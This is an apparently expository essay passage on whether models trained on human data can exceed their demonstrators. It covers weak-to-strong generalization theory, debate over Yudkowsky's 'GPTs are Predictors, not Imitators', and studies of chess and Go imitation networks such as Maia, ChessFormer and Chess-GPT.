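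Theorists have since looked for conditions under which a student beats its teacher, mostly in models much simpler than language models. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a student can do this by reducing either variance, the part of the teacher's error that comes from the particular examples it was trained on, or bias, the systematic part. When variance dominates the teacher's error, the student can always achieve an error that shrinks faster with more data than the teacher's does. Variance here is much like the scattered errors in denoising.

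The gains can be large. For one class of simple networks, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error by a factor of 10 cuts the student's by a factor of 100. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with no more capacity than its teacher and suggests that the student may improve because data is limited. A student trained on a limited number of labels cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. This fits the expectation that the advantage would disappear with unlimited data.

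*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In the paper's model, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

### Mistakes that people share

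The main objection to pooling is that people often make the same mistakes. This objection applies only to mistakes that most people make and the best people avoid, because the most likely answer is then wrong while the expert's is right. A mistake that everyone makes doesn't prevent a model from exceeding its demonstrators, since the best demonstrator makes it too. It only keeps the model within the limits of human knowledge, which is what Silver and Sutton worry about.

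Krestnikov (2026) tested this directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. He then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50%.

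Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. This is a modest departure from the ideal average, and in the right direction even before anyone lowers the temperature. Smaller models showed no such preference on these problems, and on a larger set, models of up to 3 billion parameters stayed at about 55 to 57%. Against the consistent false rule, the share was just under 50% at every size. (One false rule of a different design did lose out slightly to the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.)

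The gap was wider when the models had to write out their most likely solution. The 86-million-parameter model solved 53% of problems after training on random errors, and 36% after training on consistent ones. When the false rule was also more common than the truth, the models favored it, as in the position with the shared blunder. They gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

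A model could in principle detect that a false rule conflicts with other things it has learned, and models trained on most of the internet have far more to check against than these small ones did. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but his results are a good reason not to expect prediction alone to favour the truth over an equally consistent and equally common error.

Adding more people doesn't help if they share the same error. Li and Cai show why a learner can't detect this error by comparing teachers with one another. If every teacher's estimate is 5 too high, the estimates are the same as they would be if every teacher were correct and the true value were 5 higher. Disagreements show how the teachers' errors differ, but not what the errors have in common. Some correct answers from another source can reveal the shared error, and Li and Cai find that the number needed depends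 on how much remains unknown after comparing the teachers, which can be fairly little.

The other remedy is selection in who writes about a subject, which needs no extra labels. If most people hold a false belief about physics but physicists write most of the text on it, the model's most likely answer can still be right. This fails when people who hold the false belief write most of the text.

Neither objection defeats the claim that a model can exceed its demonstrators on a whole test, because exceeding them is defined by total score. Suppose most people give the same wrong answer to 10 questions out of 100, their errors on the other 90 are scattered, and the best person gets 80 right. A model that picks the most common answer to each question gets 90. It scores higher than anyone overall, but does worse on those 10 questions than the few people who know the right answers, and those questions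 may be the ones a user cares about most.

How often demonstrators make the same errors therefore has to be measured, and it can change as the data change. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If models write a growing share of the text that later models learn from, the number of demonstrators will rise much faster than the number of independent opinions.

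## The view that predicting people takes more skill than they have

Denoising and selection work only if somebody in the data already gives the right answer at least some of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that prediction can take a model beyond this limit, because text is often harder to predict than it was to write. If so, a model that keeps getting better at predicting people would eventually need abilities they don't have.

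### Easy to write, hard to predict

Yudkowsky's first example is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Suppose one line is "8051, 83, 97". The author picked two primes, multiplied them and put the product first. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8051 and has to work out the factors. (A person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, but that trick is quick only when the factors are close together.)

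A model that cannot predict the next digit at all gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Its loss in bits (using logarithms to base 2) is log₂ 10, or 3.3, on each digit and 13.3 on all four. A model that can factor has almost no loss on these digits.

A model can predict the factors of 8051 better than chance without being able to factor it. Two-digit numbers can only multiply to 8051 if both are above 80, and a two-digit prime always ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the model can predict the last digit with a loss of at most 2 bits. Once 83 has appeared in the text, the model can get 97 by division. But these shortcuts hardly help with large numbers. If each factor has 300 digits, the loss on the first is nearly 1,000 bits unless the model can factor the product, while the author's computer can find two such primes and multiply them almost instantly.

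This task is hard because the text gives the product before its factors. If the factors came first, the model would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before they describe the events that led to it. He thought that if everything came in causal order, a predictor could not do better than the process that produced the text.

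That process can include more than the author, though. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws that govern the planets. They imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1602, has never heard of Brahe, and has to predict each entry in his journal. It does better the more accurately it predicts the position of Mars, including when the planet will seem to move backwards across the sky. Brahe's ignorance of the laws doesn't limit how accurate these predictions can get.

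This is consistent with Proposition 1, which compares the model with what Brahe wrote after he had looked at the sky. By that standard he is almost perfect. He would have done much worse at predicting Mars's position a year ahead, and a model could beat him at that. Similarly, the author of the list knew the factors of 8051 only from having chosen them.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar view in *Ilya Sutskever*, a March 2023 interview with Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings. A user could then ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. He thought that even if no such person exists, the model could probably extrapolate from what it knows about ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

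### From a hard task to a skilled model

These examples show that human ability doesn't limit how well the task can be done. A trained model might still do much worse than the task allows, partly because rare cases barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in ten million is a digit of a large prime factor. Learning to factor would then lower the average loss by at most 0.00000033 bits per token. Reducing the loss by a tenth of a bit on a word that makes up one token in a hundred would lower the average by 0.001 bits, about 3,000 times as much. A network of limited size will therefore tend to use its capacity on the common word.

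Training also works by small changes, each of which has to lower the loss, and a partly learned factoring method may not predict any digits. Two commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* discussed this problem for hashes, codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. One said that if a hash comes before its text, a model still gains in principle by raising its chance of predicting the hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. The other replied that in practice training would select against a strategy that almost never succeeds, and the model would settle on giving each character a probability equal to its usual frequency.

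A model could memorize the factors of small numbers instead of computing them. Only 231 numbers, for example, are the product of two two-digit primes.

Brahe's journal is a more favourable case because every gain in accuracy improves the model's score. Halving the stretch of sky in which it expects Mars saves about one bit. But the model could become quite accurate by fitting curves to earlier positions, without finding anything like Newton's laws. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and they claim only that prediction is enough to surpass people "in principle".

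Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that predictors would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he didn't think the difficulty of the task was very informative. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing, since it could do as well by choosing at random.

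### Knowing better and writing worse

Even if a model learns more than its demonstrators know, its training still pushes it to reproduce their mistakes. If a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 47 + 38 = 75, a model that predicts the pupil well will also write 75, even if it could work out that the answer is 85. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being equally error-prone herself. Even so, anyone who sees only the model's output gets the pupil's wrong answer.

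Predicting mistakes may not require knowing the right answer, either. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that led to it. A model can get 75 by adding each column without carrying, without ever calculating the correct answer, 85.

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and gives a 20% probability to the exact next word. Kulveit thought predicting such random choices was like predicting lottery numbers, and that a model with limited resources would use them for something else.

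A commenter called titotal applied the same reasoning to chess. A future language model trained only on human games would use its computation to model how Magnus Carlsen thinks at his best. That would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but the model would be learning to play as humans do, and titotal expected the engine Stockfish to beat it easily.

A model that gives good answers may still have learned its methods from people. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing the model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with the conclusion it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Christiano expected each method to be better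 in some ways, because a model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the models of the time were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to do it silently, but quite good when they could "think out loud". This informal evidence fits the idea that they were copying human steps, although writing the steps out also lets a model do more computation.

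In at least one clear case, a language model predicts text by a method that no writer uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected length of the line. Despite the inhuman method, the skill isn't superhuman, since even typewriters had a bell to signal that a line was about to end.

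### Two prompts about Venus

If a model has learned something that the people who wrote its data didn't know, a user still has to find a prompt that elicits it. In Cunningham's example of the unnoticed astronomical cycle, the model repeats the astronomers' mistaken answer when asked directly about Venus, but may give the true position when completing an unfinished report ("On June the 16th Venus was observed to be").

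The wording matters because people answer questions with what they believe but fill in reports with what they saw. A user who asked whether the records contain a cycle would presumably get the answer that astronomers know of none. The user could instead have the model complete reports for hundreds of dates and look for the cycle in them.

This works only for text in which events in the world determine what comes next, such as weather records. Observation can't settle whether a law is wise in the same way. Selective reporting can also mislead a model. If scientists mostly publish experiments that worked, a model completing the results section of a paper will predict success too often.

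The case for Sutskever's prompt about an imaginary wise person is weaker. Real observations of Venus corrected the model's predictions during training, but nothing in the data shows what someone wiser than everyone would have written. The closest material is what ordinary authors have written about such people, and a model might learn to reproduce that instead, much as it would reproduce a novelist's unworkable plan for taking over the world. Extrapolating a little beyond the best people in the data seems plausible, since the data shows how better and worse thinkers differ, but it is unclear how far a model could go.

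### How much the essay proves

Kulveit agrees with Yudkowsky that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence. He objects to the essay's ending, where Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and infers that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

Kulveit replies that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will deliver, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. People and models differ in the data they receive, in their design and in their limits. To show that being set a hard task doesn't make anyone smarter, he offered a reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The reader answered that he had predicted his sensory input pretty well for those five minutes, since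 he was sitting in a quiet room, and that training can change a network much more than experience can change a brain.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do a GPT's task. He was arguing against people who think a model trained on human text can't learn abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought parts of the argument didn't support the conclusion. He preferred to say that the whole universe generates the text a model reads, just as it generates what a person sees.

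Another commenter objected that the essay defends a modest claim and then concludes a bold one. In the commenter's view, the examples show that the training task is prediction and that human ability isn't enough to do it perfectly, but the title and last line make a claim about what kind of thing the trained model is. In a later exchange, a defender replied that the essay's point is that training keeps encouraging improvement after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky confirmed a similar reading, on which the same holds for practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi.

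This answers the charge by defending only the modest claim. That claim is enough to refute the view that learning to predict people can never take a model past human level, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular model will surpass people, or that it will think in an inhuman way if it does.

### Telling prediction apart from pooling

If a model beats people at guessing the next word, either this view or pooling could explain it. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, which no single mind could do. He thought humanity would do significantly better if each person studied one other person in depth and predicted only them. The model's advantage may therefore be breadth, which pooling already explains.

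More informative evidence would come from testing models on results that nobody knew when the training text was written. A model could beat the average forecaster just by combining what different people knew, so it would have to beat the best forecast that people could have made by combining that knowledge themselves. The clearest test would use the records of a single observer, such as Brahe's journal, because the model would have no one else's knowledge to add. If a model trained on those records predicted later observations better than the observer could, it would have learned something from the world that the observer had not. Tests on simulated orbits, and on models trained only on old text, come close to this.

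Cunningham's two prompts allow another comparison. If a model has only pooled people's beliefs, both prompts should tend to give the astronomers' answer. A more accurate answer to the second prompt, the observation report, would be a sign that the model contains knowledge the astronomers lack. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people who write observation reports may be better informed than people who answer questions, which would be selection again. To rule that out, the completed report would have to be more accurate than any astronomer's forecast.

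## Chess models trained only on human games

Researchers can choose which chess players a model learns from and then measure how well it plays. In the studies so far, models trained on weak players' games have beaten those players, while models trained on strong players' games have stayed well below the best of those players. The reason for this difference is less clear. Strong players may make too few scattered mistakes for a model to average away, or the networks may be unable to match players who calculate moves ahead.

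### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict people's chess moves. Each network trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating range. The lowest range starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess through self-play, but Maia trains on human games instead. It plays the move it gives the highest probability, without search.

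Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the nine Maia models plays above the rating range it trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out, which is the same effect as denoising. They give no ratings for the models' play, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

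Measurements in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* fit the committee explanation. Maia 1100 picked the same move as Stockfish, at search depth 15, in 42% of positions. Players rated about 1100 matched Stockfish roughly 36% of the time, and players rated about 1900 matched it 41% of the time. By this measure, a committee of weak players does as well as one much stronger player. The comparison is rough because Maia was tested on positions from games at all nine rating levels, while the players were measured only on their own games. It also ignores how bad the moves that differ from Stockfish's are. Maia 1900 agreed with Stockfish 46% of the time, only four percentage points more than Maia 1100, although it was trained on games by players rated 800 points higher.

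Averaging over many players does not remove the mistakes they share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the networks predict that people will play a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500. The networks trained on weaker players therefore play the wrong move themselves.

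The number of training games is unlikely to limit Maia. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, needs about 12 million games of self-play to get from random moves to a rating of 3000.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues designed ChessFormer to test whether a model can beat the best player in its data. They started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. These are upper limits, so the 1500 set also includes the weaker players' games.

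Each model has 50 million parameters and takes a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It is given no board, rules or player ratings, so it has to infer from the text where the pieces are.

Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of levels 1, 3 and 5. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The extra attempts help at temperature 1, where the model may write something different each time, but they help little near temperature 0, where it will almost always repeat the same illegal move. The rule therefore puts low temperatures at a disadvantage, so lowering the temperature may help more than the results show.

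At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first. The model with the 1500 cut-off did not exceed the players whose games it was trained on at any temperature. None of the three did at temperature 1, as Proposition 1 predicts.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at low temperature against Stockfish level 1. For every move it made, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

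| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |

The gain of 2.15 percentage points is an average per move, and these games lasted about 38 moves. It came mostly from large improvements in a small share of positions, with some gains above 5 points, as one would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player. However, this compares the model with itself at another temperature. The comparison explains how the model improves, but only the ratings can show that it beat the players it learned from.

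### How far to trust the ratings

Zhang and colleagues linked ChessFormer's rating to its demonstrators' ratings in several steps. They first had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia networks, which gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142 for Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5, with stated uncertainties of 45 to 59 points. They then used those ratings to rate ChessFormer. The Stockfish project's own estimates are 1468 for level 1 and about 2204 for level 5, both within 100 points of Zhang and colleagues' figures, though the scales differ.

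ChessFormer 1000 scored about 450 points above its cut-off, so an error of even 200 points would not change the conclusion. The 1300 model's margin of about 200 points is less certain. Given the uncertainty, the 1500 model could be slightly above or below its cut-off.

Every opponent in this chain was a program, and results against programs do not always carry over to people, as the 600-point difference between the two Lichess ratings of the network by Ruoss and colleagues showed. Results against one program do not always carry over to another, either. *CHSM8* reports ratings for a version of ChessFormer 1500 and for Maia-2, a later Maia. ChessFormer was rated higher based on games against Stockfish, 1733 to 1657, but Maia-2 was rated higher based on all the games in the study, 1814 to 1642. Rated games between ChessFormer 1000 and people on Lichess would be a more direct test.

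Even then, the model would have one advantage that has little to do with pooling. Lichess players usually have between 3 and 10 minutes each for a whole game, and their ratings reflect the blunders they make in a hurry. The model never runs short of time, so part of its lead over a 1000-rated player may come from that player's lack of time.

### Why the advantage ended at 1500

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing because its training data were less diverse. They suggest that players rated 1000 choose moves much as players rated 1500 would with random mistakes added, but that players rated 1500 don't resemble players rated 2000 in this way.

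To check this, they measured how widely players' choices spread in each position. If *p* is the share of players who chose a given move, the measure is

diversity = −[sum of p × log₂ p over all moves] / log₂(number of legal moves)

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if their choices are spread evenly over every legal move. With 30 legal moves, an even split between two of them gives 0.20 and an even split between four gives 0.41. The average was highest for the data with the 1000 rating cut-off, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as the explanation requires.

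The measurement covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, or about 3,000 positions per data set. Positions from the middlegame, where many games are decided, rarely recur, so they are mostly missing.

A more basic problem is that the diversity measure ignores move quality. Players who split evenly between two sound openings get the same score as players who split evenly between a good move and a blunder. Denoising works only if the best move is more common than any other move, and two data sets can be equally diverse when only one meets that condition.

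The diversity explanation fits three data points, but it is still a hypothesis because Zhang and colleagues did not vary diversity while holding the players' strength constant. Their theory supports their claim that diversity is essential for beating the demonstrators, but the chess experiment doesn't show that a lack of diversity stopped the third model from doing so.

All three models may have ended up near 1500 because a network of this size, reading moves as text, had trouble playing any better after the training it received. Maia gives some support to this explanation. According to its developers, even the network trained on players rated from 1900 to 1999 plays above that range, so the advantage over the training players doesn't have to end at 1500. Maia receives the board position directly and doesn't have to reconstruct it from text.

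But the network can't be the whole explanation. *CHSM8* gives a rating of 1873 to Chess-GPT, a model of about the same size and design that learned from stronger players, against 1733 for ChessFormer 1500. This kind of network can therefore play better than ChessFormer 1500 did. Either the stronger players or differences in the amount of training could account for the gap. (The file name of the ChessFormer version in that test suggests about ten times as many training steps as the original paper lists.)

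### Models trained on stronger players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT on 16 million Lichess games, with no limit on the players' ratings. The model learned to do more than repeat those games. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

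The players in Chess-GPT's training games had an average rating of 1690. Chess-GPT scored 64% against Stockfish level 0, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. That score corresponds to a rating of about 1400. Stockfish's official ratings may be somewhat low compared with Lichess ratings, since Zhang and colleagues measured level 1 at 84 points above its official figure. Even with those 84 points added, Chess-GPT is about 200 points below the average player in its training games.

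The rating of 1873 in *CHSM8* is for the same model. In the games used for that rating, Stockfish played at a nominal strength of 2000, and the software considered only legal moves. The model's two ratings differ by more than 400 points, so the figures in this section should be compared only within a study.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from 2023, became known for playing chess well by continuing a written record of a game. OpenAI has said that the chess games in GPT-4's training data were by players rated 1800 or more. It may have used the same games to train GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its statement about GPT-4 doesn't establish that. The 1800 figure is also a minimum, so the games could include some by world champions. Only a rating higher than theirs could then show that the model plays better than the best player in its training data.

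### Copies of grandmasters

If a model inherited its demonstrators' strength, training it on grandmasters should produce something close to a grandmaster. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, made ten copies of Chess-GPT and trained each one further on the games of a single grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. The average rating in these games was 2817. (The data are not purely human. Where a player had resigned and Stockfish found a forced mate within ten moves, the researchers added the mating moves.)

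Against Stockfish level 0, the original Chess-GPT scored 54% when it always played its most likely move. Training copies of it on grandmasters' games raised the score to between 58% and 66%, but these scores correspond to ratings of only about 1375 to 1430.

Some of the shortfall comes from illegal moves. A single illegal move lost the game, and the copies played only about 78% to 87% of their games without making one. When the software allowed only legal moves, the five best copies averaged 77%, or a rating of about 1530. That is still nearly 1,300 points below the grandmasters, far more than a difference in rating scales could plausibly explain.

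The copies nevertheless predicted between 45% and 50% of their grandmaster's moves in games they had not seen. A copy can match half of a grandmaster's moves and still play weakly, because the other half may include a blunder that loses the game. The copies also had little data to learn from. Each player had between 1,200 and 11,000 games before some were set aside for testing, and the copy with the fewest games was the weakest.

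Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five best copies into one model. At many points in the network, a small routing component selects which two copies to use for the current position. The combined model scored 70%, more than any single copy. It also beat control models whose parts were trained on random portions of the same games, so part of the gain came from training each part on a different player. Although the combined model outperforms each specialist copy, it is still far weaker than the grandmasters.

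*CHSM8*, a technical report from October 2026, describes a larger model of the same name, with 210 million parameters. The model learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. Its software scores only legal moves, so illegal moves can't have lowered its rating. It reached 1837 on the report's scale, but was already at about 1700 after the first 5% of training.

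Further training on 26 million games, each with at least one player rated 2200 or more, raised the model's rating to 1890. The developer then made 14 copies and trained each on the games of one famous player. All 14 were rated between 1850 and 1910. The copy trained on Carlsen's games was rated 1903, compared with Carlsen's FIDE rating of 2823. The copy trained on Nakamura's games shifted furthest towards its player's choices and became the weakest of the 14.

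These copies are poor evidence of how a faithful imitation of Carlsen would play, because they barely learned to imitate. Their accuracy at predicting a player's moves rose by at most 3.2 percentage points. Even the largest collection had only about 2 million positions, compared with 78 billion in the original training.

The model rated 1890 is more informative, but whether it is weaker than its typical demonstrator depends on the rating scale. The network by Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2505 in *CHSM8* but earned 2895 against people on Lichess. If the same 390-point difference applied to the 1890 model, it would be rated about 2280 on Lichess, among the weaker of the players rated 2200 or more. One network is not enough to establish a conversion between the scales. Even at 2280, the model would be far from the best player in its data, since the world's top players also play on Lichess.

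Maia-3, a 79-million-parameter model that also predicts human moves, reached 2271 on the same scale, so 1890 is not a general limit on imitation. (Maia-3's architecture, Chessformer, is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer.) Nor is 1890 a limit on networks of this size, since a network with only 9 million parameters, trained on a chess engine's output, reached 2403 without search.

### Telling a model how well to play

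A model trained on games by players of many strengths has to predict both beginners' and experts' moves. If it can tell the two apart, a user might get better play by asking it to play like an expert.

Developers usually control the playing strength of these models by supplying ratings during training. The network learns which moves are likely at each rating, and the user chooses a rating when the network plays. The Maia project's website, Maia Chess, offers an engine that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. *CHSM8* tested Maia-3 with the rating set to 2800 for both players.

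Setting a high rating can bring a chess model's play closer to that of the strongest players in its data, but doesn't by itself take it past them. The same is true of telling a language model that a prompt comes from an expert programmer. A user could enter a rating higher than anyone's in the data, but the chess model would have to extrapolate because it would have no examples of such play. One model set to 2800 was rated 2271, which suggests that it has trouble reaching even the levels it has seen, though the two numbers are on different scales.

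Written instructions worked less well in *CHSM8*, whose later versions accept a description of how to play. In an early version, eight prompts for strong play gave ratings between 1765 and 1836, and eight for weak play gave ratings between 1778 and 1839. With no prompt, the rating was 1828. Instructions about style did change how the model played. With a prompt to castle queenside and attack, it castled queenside in 39% of the games in which it castled, up from 10%.

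The difference comes from the training data, in which every description was of a player rated 2200 or higher. Text about weak play was therefore never paired with weak moves, so a model can't learn from this data what "play badly" means on a chessboard.

Karvonen found a way to change Chess-GPT's skill level without any instruction. The model was never given ratings, but a simple classifier using its internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same classifier was 69.3% accurate on a network with random weights. Estimating skill evidently helps the model predict the next move.

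He then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result is a list of numbers called a "skill vector". He added it to the model's activity during play to make the model stronger, or subtracted it to make the model weaker.

| Starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
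| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Each score comes from 5,000 games between the 50-million-parameter model and Stockfish level 0. After 20 random moves, the classifier labeled 99.4% of games as played by weak players. The unchanged model apparently continued as such players would. Adding the vector restored much of its ability, an improvement equivalent to about 230 rating points.

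This is good evidence that an imitator can have more chess skill than its play shows, as we would expect if predicting people takes more skill than they have. In normal games, however, the vector added only about 20 points. Karvonen suggests that the average training game may already have been above the model's ability, leaving little unused skill for the vector to bring out. The experiment recovered unused skill in strange positions, but it did not raise the model to the level of the average player in its training data.

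### A test of the two explanations

| Model | Demonstrators' ratings | Model's rating | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nine ranges, from 1100 upwards | Above each range, no figures given | Developers' account |
| ChessFormer 1000 | Up to 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | Up to 1300 | About 1500 | Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | Up to 1500 | No gain over 1500 | Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 |
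| Chess-GPT | 1690 on average | About 1400 | Stockfish level 0 |
| Copies in *Mixture of Masters* | 2817 on average | About 1375 to 1430 | Stockfish level 0 |
| Copies in *CHSM8* | Famous players, Carlsen at 2823 | 1850 to 1910 | Stockfish at a nominal 2000 |

The model's advantage over its demonstrators shrinks as the demonstrators get stronger, and models trained on the strongest demonstrators are much weaker than them. But the rows also differ in network, amount of data, treatment of illegal moves and rating scale. The three ChessFormer rows are the only ones that differ in little besides the demonstrators.

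A better experiment would train one kind of network on a series of narrow rating ranges, from perhaps 800 to 2400, with the same number of games in each. Every model would play only legal moves, at temperature 1 and near 0, against people from the same pool as its demonstrators. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether the rating at which the models lose their advantage over their demonstrators depends on network size. If it doesn't, the demonstrators' mistakes would be the more likely cause of the loss.

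Testing diversity directly would require demonstrators who are equally strong but make different kinds of mistakes. A program that plays at about 2000 could make random legal moves often enough to lower its rating to 1500. A second program could reach 1500 by always making the same mistake in the same kind of position. If improvement depends on mistakes being scattered, a model trained on the first program's games should recover much of the lost strength, while a model trained on the second's should gain little. If the first model also stayed at 1500, the network would be the more likely obstacle. The experiment would take little computing by current standards, since each ChessFormer took 6 to 12 hours to train on Nvidia H100 hardware.

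## Go, and chess networks taught by engines

Models trained on the best chess players' games may fall so far short of those players because game records leave out their calculation. Researchers can test this more directly with Go programs and chess engines by turning off the search and measuring how much strength is lost. When they train a model on an engine's output, they can also choose what to record from its search, such as the move it picked or a score for every legal move.

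### Predicting experts and playing like one

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It guessed the player's move in 55.2% of test positions. Aja Huang, a co-author who is a 6 dan amateur, tried the same task on a random sample and got 52%, with an uncertainty of 5.8 points, so the network predicted about as well as he did. (Amateur ranks rise from double-digit kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan.)

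The network was a much weaker player than Huang. Without search, it beat GnuGo, an older program, in 97% of games, but it won only 11% against Pachi, which simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) ranks Pachi at 2 dan with that much search. An 11% win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 360 rating points, or roughly one and a half Go ranks. The network was therefore around 1 kyu or 1 dan, about five ranks below Huang, even though he was no better at the prediction task.

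*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) explains why a network that predicts moves well may not play well. As with the chess models, the moves it gets wrong may be terrible, and its mistakes can lead to positions unlike those it trained on.

In Clark and Storkey's tests, too, the network that predicted moves more accurately did not win more games. They trained one network design on two collections of games, and it correctly predicted 41.1% of moves in 81,000 professional games and 44.4% in 86,000 games from KGS. The version trained on professional games won 87% to 91% of its games against GnuGo, depending on the scoring rules, compared with 85% to 86% for the KGS version. Against the stronger program Fuego, it won 14%, compared with 12%. With 200 games per match, these differences could be chance. Clark and Storkey put both networks at about 4 or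 5 kyu.

Some of what makes a network good at predicting Go moves doesn't help it play. Players often reply near the previous move, so a network can gain accuracy by guessing in that area. The prediction accuracy of an earlier network by other researchers fell from 34.6% to 21.8% when it could no longer see the previous moves. Clark and Storkey deliberately withheld previous moves from their network, partly because a network that relies on the last move having been played by an expert will do badly against an opponent who isn't one.

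Accuracy predicts strength better when the networks are otherwise alike. In Maddison and colleagues' tests, a small network with 37.5% accuracy beat GnuGo in 3% of games, one with 48.0% accuracy won 62%, and the 12-layer network won 97%.

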